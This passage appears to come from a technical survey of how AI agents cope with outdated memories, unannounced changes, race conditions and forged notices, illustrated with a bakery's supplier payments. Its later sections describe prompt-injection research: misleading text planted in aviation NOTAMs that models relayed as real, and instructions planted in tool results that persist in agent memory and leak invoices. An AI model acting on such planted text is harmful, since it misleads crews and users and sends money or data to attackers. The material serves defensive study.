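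These scores predate Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 and Gemini 4, which would probably do better. *TRACE* (2026) reports a later result for only the 200 indirect scenarios. With a Qwen model, its memory system scored 39 percent and the next best system scored 18 percent. Both scores use a combined measure, so they can't be compared with Gemini's 55.2 percent.

Chao and colleagues traced the failures of LightMem, the best existing memory product they tested, to the step where it stores new information. Its search usually worked, retrieving the new information for 77.5 percent of the questions in the first two tests. When LightMem stored the new message, the old note was among the three closest in 60.5 percent of cases, but the system marked only 3.3 percent of those old notes as needing an update.

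Their own prototype, CUPMem, makes this decision when the message arrives. A language model reviews notes on the same subject and on subjects the change could affect, and marks each one as current, stale, replaced or unknown. CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68 percent. It helped least with acting on the new state, where Gemini, a much stronger model, scored higher without CUPMem than GPT-4o mini did with it.

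A broken leg heals, so the system should suspend the cycling note instead of deleting it. An estimated end date, like the one in a NOTAM, would prompt the assistant to ask about cycling again in a few months.

### Passing doubt along

CUPMem has to guess which subjects a change might affect. An agent can avoid some of this guesswork by recording, when it writes a note, which other notes that note depends on. Truth maintenance systems, which date from 1979, applied the same idea by storing the reasons for each conclusion and withdrawing the conclusion when a reason no longer held.

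Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply this to agent memory. When new evidence arrives, their system compares it with up to six existing notes. A language model classifies each pair as a duplicate, a refinement, an update, a contradiction, compatible at different times, or unrelated. If the pair is an update, the system marks the old note "superseded" and follows the recorded links. It labels any note that the old one supported "needs verification", and any decision based on that note "historical only". All other notes stay "active". If two paths lead to the same note, it gets the more serious label.

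The software never deletes a note's text, since an old note may correctly answer a question about the past. For questions about the present, it moves active notes up the search results and superseded ones down. Before the agent answers, a language model checks whether the question assumes a superseded fact. If so, the software adds both the old fact and the current one to the prompt.

Suppose the flour supplier, Peeters, writes to the bakery on 1 February that it has merged into a larger company, Noordgraan. The letter contains no new account number, tax number or contact. These details are invented, but the labels follow PACMI's rules.

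| Note | Link | Label after the letter | What the agent should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peeters is the company that sells us flour | The letter updates it | Superseded | Use it only for questions about the past |
| Supplier's bank account | Supported by the first note | Needs verification | Phone before paying |
| Supplier's tax number | Supported by the first note | Needs verification | Look it up in the official register |
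| Contact: Els, in sales | Supported by the first note | Needs verification | Ask during the same call |
| Payment of €20,000 prepared for 5 February | Used the bank account | Historical only | Prepare it again once the account is confirmed |
| Bank account of Peters Packaging | None | Active | Pay as usual |

A system that judged notes by similarity might have cast doubt on Peters Packaging because its name is almost the same. It might also have missed the prepared payment, which may contain only an account number and an amount.

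The call may reveal that the account and tax number have changed but that Els still handles the bakery's orders, so "needs verification" is a better label than "false". *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) reports one set of tests in which 2,047 records lay downstream of a change but only 608 records were stale. If the same 30 percent applied to the supplier's account, the expected loss on a €20,000 payment would be about €6,000, and the €15 call would still be well worth making. The links can also miss stale records, as they did with 55 in those tests.

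The bakery would need to change two of PACMI's rules. A note that needs verification still gets a small boost in searches about the present, so the agent could still retrieve the old account, with only a label as protection. The payment tool should refuse any account with that label. PACMI also never treats a note that depends on another as directly replaced, so if Noordgraan later sent its account number in a separate letter, the system would not mark the old account as superseded. The published tests could not reveal this because each case had only one piece of new evidence, which concerned the first note in the chain.

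### PACMI's gains and costs

Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 invented cases, each with six notes, one piece of new evidence and three questions. PACMI answered 99 percent of the 300 questions correctly. The best alternative, which links related notes but doesn't track whether they are still valid, answered 90 percent correctly. The whole difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact, on which PACMI scored 97 percent and the alternative scored 71 percent.

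PACMI made 400 calls to a language model, not counting those that produced the answers, while the alternative made 100. The difference is about 12 calls for each error PACMI avoided. All 300 additional calls came from checking questions for outdated assumptions, so their number grows with the number of questions rather than the number of updates.

That check also produced most of the gain. Without it, errors on the 100 questions with outdated assumptions rose from 3 to 50. When the agent didn't pass doubt along the links, errors on all 300 questions rose only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. With six notes and room for five search results, the model nearly always saw the new evidence and could work out the consequences itself. An agent with thousands of notes might benefit more from the links, but the experiment can't show that.

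The researchers also supplied the links by hand, and every case used the same chain of three notes. A real agent would have to record its own links, and any it missed would leave notes wrongly marked as active. Software can record some links reliably. For example, when the agent prepares a payment, the payment tool can store the number of the note that supplied the account.

The clearest warning is against rewriting old notes. A simpler system in the same comparison had a language model edit them in place. It recognised every directly replaced note but answered only 42 percent of the questions about the past, because it had overwritten the earlier values. The bakery will need those values to explain to an accountant why a January payment went to Peeters.

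### Dependence on a signal

Outdated notes on how to do something can also make an agent do worse than it would with no memory, according to Ren and Zhang, who cite tests with WK-Drift, a 2026 benchmark covering question answering, code and clinical tasks. But WK-Drift gives the agent a structured description of each change, so it doesn't test whether the agent can discover the change.

StaleBench, STALE and PACMI also start from new evidence. If Peeters merges into Noordgraan and nobody tells the agent, every note about the supplier stays active, and on 5 February the agent pays €20,000 into the old account.

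## Checking before acting when nothing announces the change

An agent has to check for unannounced changes, such as Peeters's merger, itself. In a precondition check, the agent reads the live system just before an action to confirm the facts the action depends on.

### The StaleWorld experiment

The Venmo payment to a reassigned phone number comes from StaleWorld, a benchmark that Ren and Zhang built to measure how much unannounced changes hurt an agent with a memory. It has 787 tasks in simulated versions of apps, including Venmo, Spotify, Gmail and a phone's contacts. In some tasks the agent has to answer a question, such as which song in a library the user has played most, and in others it has to take an action, such as paying back a friend.

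The agent attempts each task in six separate sessions and keeps its notes from one to the next. Between the third and fourth sessions, the researchers alter the databases so that the correct answer or recipient changes. The agent also does the same six sessions in a copy of the apps where nothing changes.

The unaltered copy is needed because agents also fail for other reasons, and they improve as they collect notes. On the 700 main tasks, when the data changed, the success rate of an agent with ordinary memory fell from 78.4 percent in the first three sessions to 18.4 percent in the last three. In the unaltered apps, it rose from 78.6 to 83.4 percent. The change in the data therefore lowered the agent's success rate by 64.8 points, counting the 60.0 points it lost and the 4.8 it would otherwise have gained.

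| Agent | Unaltered apps, last three sessions | Altered apps, last three sessions | First session after the change | Actions on the wrong target | Model cost per success after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 72.4% | 68.9% | 70.1% | 1 | 3.5 US cents |
| Ordinary memory | 83.4% | 18.4% | 14.7% | 143 | 6.3 US cents |
| Memory with checks | 80.7% | 70.6% | 65.7% | 1 | 2.3 US cents |

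When the agent with ordinary memory had an old answer to a question in its notes, it submitted that answer all 1,260 times. On tasks that required an action, it finished 43 percent after the change, compared with 37 percent for the agent without memory. But in another 17 percent of those sessions, it paid, messaged or otherwise acted on the wrong target.

Ren and Zhang also reworded the requests and put notes from 56 tasks into one shared memory, in case repeating a request word for word had made old notes unusually easy to find. Ordinary memory's score still fell from 91.7 percent in the unaltered apps to 25.6 percent in the altered ones, with 73 actions on the wrong target.

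### Rereading the facts behind a note

Ren and Zhang's remedy is to store the facts that an answer rested on along with the answer. For the Venmo payment, it works like this:

1. In the first session, the agent looks up the phone number, finds the contact and that contact's Venmo address, and pays. The software saves the address, together with the contact and address that the number led to.
2. When the user makes the request again, the software retrieves the note and confirms that the saved address follows from the saved facts. This step needs no lookup and catches a note that somebody has corrupted.
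3. The software looks up the phone number again in the live contacts.
4. If the contact and address are the same as before, the agent pays that address. The matching facts establish only whom to pay, so the agent still has to make the new payment.
5. If they differ, the agent ignores the old address and solves the task from scratch. If it succeeds, the software saves a new note with the new facts.

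In the notation for stale beliefs, each saved fact is a read-only query *f* and the value it returned in the original state W₀. The software reuses an earlier answer in a later state W₁ only if *f*(W₁) = *f*(W₀) for every saved query. It runs these queries without calling the language model. When the task is a question, it can also submit the confirmed answer without the model, so reuse takes very little computation.

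In the first session after the change, the checks rejected all 537 outdated notes. None of the 4,615 notes that passed a check was out of date. In a separate test where only irrelevant records changed, such as other contacts, the checks rejected no valid notes in 3,271 attempts. Removing only the checks reduced success in the first session after the change from 65.7 to 8.0 percent and increased actions on the wrong target from 1 to 111.

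The perfect detection scores are partly due to the experiment's design. The researchers wrote the checks by hand for each family of tasks and confirmed before the experiment that every check would reject the old answer after the planned change. The scores therefore show how much a good check helps, but they are weak evidence of how hard it is to write one.

The checking agent succeeded only a little more often than an agent with no memory (70.6 against 68.9 percent), and it did slightly worse in the first session after the change. The saving was clearer, as each success cost about a third less.

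In the unaltered apps, the checking agent did slightly worse than ordinary memory. Ren and Zhang attribute this partly to the prompt for ordinary memory, which helped the agent even in the first session, before it had any notes. The checking agent also deleted valid notes whenever it ran out of steps. A later version keeps those notes, replays saved program code when the facts match, and otherwise tells the model which fact changed. On a sample of 100 tasks in the unaltered apps, it still scored 84.3 percent, against 87.3 percent for ordinary memory.

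### The cost of checking against solving afresh

The *p* · *L* rule compares checking a belief with trusting it. An agent that can work out the answer again can also ignore its note altogether. Let *S* be the cost of solving the task from scratch, *R* the cost of reusing a confirmed note, *C* the cost of the check, and *v* the chance that the note is still valid. An agent that checks always pays *C*, then pays *R* if the note is valid and *S* if it isn't:

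*C* + *v* · *R* + (1 − *v*) · *S*

This is less than *S* when

*C* < *v* · (*S* − *R*)

Checking a note is therefore worthwhile when the check costs less than the saving from reusing the note multiplied by the chance that the note is valid. Suppose the bakery's agent can find a supplier's delivery address by searching old emails, which costs 30 cents of model time. Reusing a confirmed note costs 5 cents, a saving of 25 cents. Checking the note by rereading the supplier's record costs 2 cents, so it is worthwhile if the note has more than an 8 percent chance of being valid.

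Some answers depend on so many facts that checking them saves no time. If the owner asks how much the bakery spent on flour last year, rereading every invoice takes about as long as adding them up again. Ren and Zhang simulated 5,000 combinations of conditions to find where this happens. Checking took 6.0 units on average when an answer depended on one fact and 11.5 when it depended on many. Solving afresh took 11.5 in both cases.

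The condition assumes that the check catches every change. On a €20,000 payment, even a rare miss can cost more than the model time saved by reusing the earlier result. The agent should therefore work out the account again if it can use a better source than the check did.

### Fixed expiry ages

A simpler policy is to give every note a time-to-live, a fixed age after which the agent discards it. Ren and Zhang compared this with checking on 49 tasks, each run over ten sessions. The apps first stayed the same, then changed harmlessly, then changed in ways that affected the answer. The timing of these changes varied by task. The study measured resource use by combining app requests, model calls and text processed.

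| Policy | Success after changes that mattered | Model calls per session during harmless changes | Overall cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary memory, no expiry | 12.0% | 3.0 | 88 |
| Expiry after two sessions | 69.6% | 7.1 | 113 |
| Expiry after three sessions | 70.1% | 5.6 | 99 |
| Expiry after four sessions | 65.8% | 4.9 | 91 |
| Checks with repair | 89.1% | 0.9 | 59 |

A short age limit on notes wastes work because the agent keeps discarding notes that are still correct. It also misses changes, since a note written yesterday passes a two-day limit even if the fact changed this morning. A longer limit saves work but keeps outdated notes in use longer. If a change comes at a random time before a note expires, the agent relies on the outdated note for half the limit on average.

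Part of the checking method's lead probably came from something other than catching changes. This version replays saved code and explains what changed, so it may also have completed more tasks that the other agents would have failed even if nothing had changed.

Because facts change at different rates, a single age limit for all of an agent's notes is "either wasteful or unsafe", according to *ToolCaching* (2026). *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) uses the example of a share price with a 20 percent chance of changing in five minutes. It multiplies that by three to get a 60 percent chance that the price is stale after 15 minutes. This overstates the risk because it counts changes to a price that is already stale. If each five-minute period carries an independent 20 percent chance of a change, the figure is 49 percent. By contrast, code patterns that change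 at a rate of 0.01 percent a day have a less than 0.1 percent chance of being stale after nine days.

Expiry still makes sense when checking a belief takes as much work as refreshing it. To check whether the spare-parts shop's opening hours have changed, the agent has to open the web page that lists them, which is also how it would refresh them. It can save work only by deciding how long to wait before opening the page again.

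### Checks that miss changes

To confirm which song a user has played most, Ren and Zhang's software rereads the list of songs and the play counts of the top three. This quick check misses a song that jumps from tenth place to first. In 18 tasks designed to exploit this weakness, it caught none of the changes. A check that read every item caught all 18, but averaged about 28 reads instead of 9. The bakery would face the same choice if its agent had to confirm which of 40 mills was cheapest.

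Writing checks by hand is also impractical for an agent that takes on any task its owner thinks of. Ren and Zhang therefore had the model write its own checks, using the model calls left after solving the task. The software accepted a check only if it changed nothing, finished within 15 seconds, made at least two reads and took much less work than solving the task. The model wrote acceptable checks for 54 of the 87 remaining tasks, which had no handwritten ones. When the data changed, these checks rejected 34 of 37 outdated notes and missed the other three because they left out a secondary fact. The agent succeeded 55.9 percent of the time after the change, about the same as with no memory (55.2 percent) and far more often than with ordinary memory (36.8 percent).

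Another way to find the facts that matter is to remove or alter one stored record at a time and check whether the agent's proposed action changes, as the system in *StateWise* (2026) does. If the agent would pay a different account without a certain note, the software verifies that note before the agent acts. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) instead lets the agent choose which facts to reread and counts each reread as one step.

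Rereading the database is enough in StaleWorld's apps because it is the final authority on who owns a phone number. The bakery's supplier list only records what suppliers have told the bakery, so if Peeters changes banks without telling anyone, rereading the list will turn up the old account. A useful check has to reach someone who would know about the change.

The simulated apps also had no network delays or limits on how often the agent could read, and nobody else changed the data during a session. Most of the results come from one open model with 27 billion parameters. A second model, which uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, acted on the wrong target 19 times with no memory at all and 18 times with checks, because checking a note doesn't prevent mistakes that don't come from the note.

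### Whether stronger models look again

A more capable agent might recheck important facts without being told to. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EnvOS* with Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated workplace. In one task, the agent had to book a clinic appointment that fitted its user's email and calendar. The booking site showed a session's location, then changed it without notice when the agent started to book. In the other task, the agent approved an insurance claim after the policy's payment limit had changed. The correct payment was the smaller of the current limit and the claim minus the deductible.

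| Task and model | No extra information | Reminder to check, with a link | Current value shown before the final step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

Opus 5 reread the insurance policy every time but missed every change of location in the clinic task when it got no extra information. The insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at approval, which may have prompted it to look again, while the clinic instructions had no similar cue. A general reminder was a poor substitute for such a cue, since the agent followed the link in only one of the 16 attempts that offered it.

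There were so few attempts that only the clinic result is reliable. Sonnet's improvement is not statistically significant once the researchers correct for all the tests they ran, and Gemini's could be due to chance. Still, the clinic result supports having software read the current value and put it on the confirmation screen, instead of asking the model to check.

### Changes between the check and the action

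Even after a thorough check, things can change before the agent acts. Programmers call this interval the gap between time of check and time of use. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) were the first to study it in language-model agents, using 66 tasks. They reworded prompts, monitored the data for changes and fused tools. Together, these measures reduced the share of runs with such a gap only from 12 to 8 percent.

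Agents get little practice with this problem because, as *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) points out, the environment in conventional training waits while the model reasons. Newer tests remove that pause. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), for example, simulates apps in which events happen whether or not the agent acts. Using subagents can cause the same problem. In *Async-RBench* (2026), a main agent keeps working while its subagents run, and the task's state may change before their results arrive. All nine agents tested completed fewer tasks this way than when the results arrived in batches. Prompting three of them to rebuild their plan after every result raised their scores for handling updates by at most 3.5 points.

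Web pages change within seconds. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents that operate a browser. In one case, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost $600 or less. It saw a price of $500 and bought the ticket, but the page had updated to $700 while the agent was deciding. All ten agents failed cases like this. Three avoided errors when an advertisement moved a button, because they selected the button itself instead of a position on the screen.

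Adding a warning about page updates to the prompt made no measurable difference. Jiang and colleagues then had software record relevant changes to the page while the agent was thinking and cancel the action if it found any. This prevented the errors in all 14 test cases. The software cut the time in which a change could go unnoticed before the click from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds. It can't eliminate that gap because browsers have no way to freeze a page while an agent clicks. It also cancels actions when a harmless advertisement refreshes, and the test counted errors prevented rather than tasks completed.

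The risk of acting on an outdated fact grows with the time since the last check and with how often the fact changes. If a supplier changes its bank account every four years on average, the chance of a change in the 10 seconds after a check is about one in 13 million. But if the agent prepares a €20,000 payment and the owner takes three days to approve it, the chance is about 0.2 percent and the expected loss is €41. Repeating the phone call costs €15, so the agent should call again after the approval.

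### Conditional writes

A database can close the gap between checking and writing for its own records by doing both in one indivisible step. In a conditional write, the agent's software sends a change with a condition, such as "mark this invoice as paid if it is still approved", and the database rejects the change if the condition no longer holds. A common condition is that the record's version tag, a number or code that changes with every edit, is the same as when the agent read it. According to *S-Bus* (2026), the web has had a standard for this since 1999. A server labels a page or record with an "ETag", and a program sends the label back in an "If-Match" field when it requests a change.

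A version tag can't distinguish a harmless edit from an important one. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences with 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a failed job or deleting an unused file. They had another program change the data just before the agent's write.

| Test before the write | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Unsafe writes, as a share of all attempts |
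| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 45.5% |
| A separate read, then an unconditional write | 0% | 45.5% |
| Conditional on no change anywhere | 100% | 0% |
| Conditional on the record's version | 80% | 0% |
| Conditional on the facts the action needs | 0% | 0% |

The separate read was useless here because every change came after it. When changes came at random times, it let through at most 0.2 percent unsafe writes, so it is still much better than not checking. The 80 percent figure depends on the mix of harmless changes that the researchers chose.

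Testing only the facts the action needs gave the best results, but someone has to list those facts. In five further cases, the list left out something that made the action unsafe, such as an expired approval, and this test missed all five. The version tag stopped the three in which the record had changed. The bakery should therefore use the version tag for a large payment. If the tag blocks the payment needlessly, the bakery only has to check the record again.

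The software must also store the version tag, rather than rely on the model to copy it. When Zheng and colleagues let the models copy the version number into their requests, 4.9 percent of attempts led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the software kept it. Some models wrote a different number from the one they had seen. If another program's edit happened to raise the record's version to that number, the database accepted the write.

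In *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) treat a changed version as a reason to check whether the planned action still holds. In their example, an agent proposes an £80 refund for a defective product, under a limit of £100, and waits for approval. If the customer's display name changes, the software updates the name and continues. If the limit falls to £90, the refund can still go ahead, but if it falls to £50, or another worker has already paid the refund, the software blocks the action. If a correction shows that the product wasn't defective, the agent has to plan again. Their program made the right choice in all 15 kinds of change tested, but the developers had written explicit rules for each.

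The refund limit may also be in a different system from the order. Changing the limit then leaves the order's version unchanged, so a write that tests only the order's version will still succeed. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the system making the refund must test both versions in the same step or be able to reserve the limit until the refund is complete.

### Locks and leases

A lock makes other programs wait to use a record until the agent has finished with it. In the database test by Zheng and colleagues, 90 percent of attempts ended safely when the record was locked, compared with 74 percent when the necessary facts were tested at the moment of writing. Locking did better partly because harmful changes had to wait until after the action. That delay may be the wrong result if somebody is trying to withdraw an approval.

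Those locks lasted about half a millisecond. An agent may think for minutes or wait days for a person, and a lock held that long would stop everyone else's work. A lease is a lock that expires at a set time, so an agent that crashes can't block a record forever. But a slow agent may try to write after its lease has expired. The system therefore gives each new lease a higher number, called a fencing token, and the database rejects any write that carries an older token.

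Locking an item before the agent reads anything can save money, because an agent that can't get the lock stops before doing most of its reasoning. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends this when wasting a model call is worse than missing a chance for two agents to work on the same item.

When the database refuses a write, the agent may try again. Zheng and colleagues tested this with four small open models, in situations where every retry was unsafe. The models retried 48 percent of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried 1.6 percent of the time when the message named the failed condition and gave its current value. "The account changed on 3 February" is therefore a better error message than "version conflict".

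The bakery's payment tool should accept a supplier number and an invoice number, and look up the account itself. In one step, it should confirm that the account record is still the version the owner approved and that the invoice is unpaid, then mark the invoice "payment in progress". The bank is a separate system and can't check the bakery's records, so the tool should send the payment request only after this step. This prevents two agents from paying the same invoice, and it stops the payment if the account was corrected during the three-day wait. If Peeters has changed banks without telling the bakery, the version stays the same and every check passes, so the tool should also require a recent phone confirmation for large payments.

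## False and forged notices

A thief can try to steal the bakery's flour payment by writing to the bakery in Peeters's name and giving a new account number. Methods that help an agent act on true notices, such as showing them at the payment step, then help the thief too. But an agent that distrusts every notice will reject true ones, as Gemini 3 did when someone told it the year.

In an example with invented figures, a company runs purchasing agents for many bakeries, which together receive 1,000 notices of new supplier accounts a year, 10 of them forged. Each notice affects one payment of €20,000, which is lost if it goes to a thief's account or the supplier's old one. A lenient test rejects 60 percent of forged notices and 1 percent of true ones, while a strict test rejects 90 percent and 10 percent, respectively. A €15 phone call always establishes whether a notice is forged.

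| Policy | Forged notices accepted | True notices rejected | Cost if the agent ignores rejected notices | Cost if somebody phones about them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept everything | 10 | 0 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Lenient test | 4 | 10 | €280,000 | €80,240 |
| Strict test | 1 | 99 | €2,000,000 | €21,620 |
| Phone about every notice | 0 | 0 | | €15,000 |

The strict test stops three more forgeries than the lenient one but rejects 89 more true notices, because true notices far outnumber forged ones. The strict test costs ten times as much as accepting everything if the agent ignores rejected notices and pays into the old account, but about a ninth as much if somebody phones to check them. For payments of €150, the lenient test followed by calls would be cheapest, at €840.

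In general, let π be the share of notices that are false, *A* the loss from accepting a false one and *B* the cost of rejecting a true one. A stricter test that stops an extra share *d* of false notices and rejects an extra share *r* of true ones is worthwhile when

π · *d* · *A* > (1 − π) · *r* · *B*

With the figures above, *A* must be about 30 times *B*. An operator can often do more by reducing the harm that rejecting a notice causes than by improving the test.

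### Planted text in NOTAMs

A forger can also tamper with a genuine notice. Brooker (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment*, measured how language models respond when someone adds misleading words to item E, a NOTAM's free text, but leaves the codes in the Q line unchanged. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to change a model's behavior by hiding text in material the model reads.

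The first phase used invented notices about US airports. Brooker added one of 12 misleading passages to a notice, asked a model to assess the airport's safety, and repeated the test without the passage. Two open models passed the planted content on as real in 75.6 percent of the main attacks, compared with 0.2 percent of the tests without it. Most of this content falsely claimed authority, such as a nonexistent exemption. In 58 percent of the outputs that passed on planted content, the model's risk rating was still sound.

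Two professional pilots labelled 142 outputs without knowing which ones came from attacks. The stricter pilot failed 80 percent of the attacked outputs and 35 percent of those with no planted text. The more lenient pilot failed 25 percent and none. They disagreed mainly about what counts as a failure. The lenient pilot accepted an output if its risk rating and the real restrictions were right, while the stricter one failed any output that gave the crew an invented authority. Brooker showed them eight such outputs again with the planted text marked, and the lenient pilot changed only two labels.

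The stricter standard suits agents better. If one agent summarises notices for another, the second may act on an exemption the first invented, even though the first agent's rating was right.

In the first phase, the planted passages had conspicuous signs of tampering, and three of the four commercial models resisted them. For the second phase, Brooker took 40 real FAA notices, including 16 runway closures, and wrote 24 passages that read like ordinary NOTAM text but contradicted the codes. All seven models tested in this phase passed on some planted content and gave some ratings that were too low. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a closed runway in Atlanta the safest rating, even though it had noted that a real cancellation normally comes as a separate notice.

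Brooker's main defence was a rule in the system prompt that item E cannot override the code in the same notice, and that the model must report contradictions instead of passing them on. The rule also listed ordinary remarks to leave alone, such as reports on braking conditions. The table covers the 12 passages that Brooker wrote after settling this rule.

| Model | Rating too low, without the rule (of 40) | Rating too low, with the rule (of 40) | Altered notices flagged, with the rule (of 40) | Unaltered notices flagged, with the rule (of 60) |
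| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 0 | 38 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 | 0 | 39 | 34 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 | 0 | 38 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 11 | 0 | 37 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 0 | 38 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12 | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14 | 7 | 18 | 5 (of 59) |

With the rule, the five commercial models also passed on none of this planted content. The two open models, in the last two rows, each still passed it on in four outputs. Some of gpt-oss-20b's errors were unrelated to the attack, since it also rated 6 of 40 unaltered notices too low.

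For the open models, software helped more. It calculated a minimum severity from the Q code, without reading item E, and added it to the prompt along with the rule. Qwen then gave no low ratings, and gpt-oss-20b gave two. If the software also enforces the minimum on the model's answer, a low rating becomes impossible, but the summary can still contain planted content, as it did in five of Qwen's outputs.

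The same software searched item E for suspicious phrases and reported the result to the model. It recognised none of the 12 later passages. After it reported no conflict, six of the seven models flagged fewer altered notices, and Qwen's count fell from 23 to 11. Brooker concludes that such a filter should raise alerts but never clear a notice.

Models that resist attacks equally well can have very different false alarm rates, as the last column of the table shows. If one notice in 100 had been altered, Claude Haiku 5.5 would flag about 570 of every 1,000 notices, of which about 10 would be altered and 560 unaltered. Many of its flags concerned real oddities in the data, but a dispatcher would soon stop reading them. Opus flagged none of the 60 unaltered notices, but a sample that small is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 5 percent, or about 50 in every 1,000 notices.

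Brooker wrote both the attacks and the defences, ran each test once, and used two language models to judge whether planted content had been passed on in the second phase. No attacker could adapt to the rule. The rule also cannot detect a forged cancellation or a notice whose code and text have been changed to match, because neither contains a contradiction.

### Who may issue a notice

Aviation first protects against false notices by limiting who can publish them. Flight service stations issue many of these notices, and the FAA's rulebook, *Notice to Airmen (NOTAM)* (2026), requires them to get a list of authorised employees from each airport. Station staff write down the name, title, address and phone number of anyone who reports a condition by voice. If that person is not an authorised airport or FAA employee, staff must confirm the report before issuing a notice. Since 30 September 2026,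 they must also check that a caller reporting certain overhead lines has completed the FAA's form for proposed construction.

The rules are looser for hazards. If staff cannot reach the airport's management about an unsafe runway, they issue a notice that includes the word "UNSAFE" and tell the management afterwards. Where local agreements allow, they can also publish unconfirmed information marked "(U)" for unverified. Staff can therefore publish a report of a disabled aircraft on a runway at once, but they must wait for confirmation before publishing an unauthorised caller's report that the runway is clear again.

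Other rules protect the data after publication. British law requires organisations that handle aeronautical data to use digital error detection when they send or store it. One common method is a checksum, a number computed from the data. If a digit changes by accident, the checksum no longer matches the data. A forger can compute a new checksum, so the law also requires authentication that lets recipients confirm that an authorised source sent the data. According to EUROCONTROL, information providers in the EU must also run a security management system that assesses risks, detects security events and keeps records.

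As Brooker points out, NOTAM offices authenticate the originator and validate the format but don't test whether the free text is true, so a misleading sentence from a compromised account can pass both checks.

Spoken instructions have even weaker protection because ordinary voice radio does not authenticate the speaker. IFALPA-IFATCA's *Unlawful Communication Interference within the Mogadishu FIR* (2024), a joint bulletin from the international federations of pilots and controllers, describes "fake controllers" over Somalia. They gave crews instructions on the regular air traffic frequency, where crews would expect to hear real controllers, apparently to divert flights from their planned routes.

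### Defences for the purchasing agent

The bakery can follow the FAA's example and keep a list of who is authorised. Its software should record which publisher may change which facts, so that the tax office can change the tax rate and Peeters can change its own account, but neither can change the other's facts.

Publishers can prove their identity with digital signatures. Peeters computes a signature from the notice and a secret key, and the bakery's software checks it with a matching public key that it obtained when the two companies began to trade. If anyone alters a digit of the account number, the check fails. The signature should also cover the notice's number and date, or someone could resend a genuine notice from two years ago. Software has to check the signature, because a model may accept an unsigned notice that contains the words "digitally signed". Many small suppliers will never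 sign their notices this way, so the bakery also needs a procedure for unsigned letters.

A signature shows who sent a notice, but the notice can still be false. Air New Zealand's flight plan with the mistyped longitude, for example, would have had a valid signature.

The payment tool should read the account number only from a field reserved for it, and nothing in the free text should be able to change that field or remove a restriction. This guards against the kind of tampering Brooker tested, but a forger can still enter a false account number in the field itself. The tool can also miss a genuine exception in the free text, such as the request to pay one Christmas order into a subsidiary's account, so software should send exceptions like that to the owner.

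Before a costly action, the bakery should also consult a second source that the notice's author does not control. If it calls to confirm, it must take the phone number from the original contract, because a forged letter may give the forger's number. Two documents that copy each other count as one source. Brooker describes, but did not test, an attack in which several aviation documents refer to one another to mislead a program that checks whether sources agree.

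Finally, it should be easier for a notice to restrict what the agent does than to permit something new. A letter about a change of account does both. The software can suspend payments to the old account immediately and keep the new one blocked until somebody confirms it. If the letter is forged, this delays the bakery's payment but prevents the loss of €20,000.

The table follows five bad notices through these defences, taking each defence on its own.

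| What is wrong | Signature required | Account read only from its field | Call to a known number | Restrictions take effect first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger writes in Peeters's name | Stops it | No help | Stops it | Delays payment until somebody checks |
| Someone adds misleading text to a genuine notice | Stops it, unless they add it before signing | Stops it | Stops it | Delays payment until somebody checks |
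| A dishonest employee at Peeters signs a false notice | No help | No help | Stops it, unless that employee answers | Delays payment until somebody checks |
| Peeters mistypes its own account number | No help | No help | Stops it, if the clerk reads from a different record | Delays payment until somebody checks |
| A stranger tells the bakery to stop paying Peeters | Stops it | No help | Stops it, after the call | Makes it easier |

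The last row shows the drawback of letting restrictions through. Someone could leave the bakery without flour by sending a false suspension for every supplier, so the software should alert the owner when several suspensions arrive together. In aviation, a false closure can send an aircraft to another airport. Some notices fit neither category, such as a new tax rate, because it restricts nothing and charging too little is as wrong as charging too much.

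Check digits help a little against honest mistakes. European account numbers include two check digits that catch nearly all typing errors, but these cannot detect that Peeters sent the valid account number of another of its companies.

### Forged dates and planted memories

A forger can also make an old document look new. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, added artificial publication dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them by relevance. Newer dates moved individual passages by as many as 95 places and made the average date of the top ten up to 4.78 years more recent. The effect was smaller in larger models, but all seven showed it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

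A date can be misleading even if nobody forged it. Paleka and colleagues warn that websites update pages without changing the stated publication date, and that comments or sidebars can add newer material to an old article. The bakery's software should therefore record when it received each notice, and order notices from the same publisher by their signed sequence numbers.

False information can do more lasting damage once an agent saves it. If a planted email persuades an agent that its user wants invoices forwarded to a stranger, the agent may leak every later invoice if it saves that supposed preference, but perhaps only one if it has no memory. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemoryDojo* by planting an instruction in a single tool result and following the agent through later sessions without interfering again. They used 155 series of tasks and five memory systems,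 including Graphiti. All five systems were susceptible, to widely varying degrees, and tailoring the planted text to each system raised the attack's success by about 2 to 31 percent.

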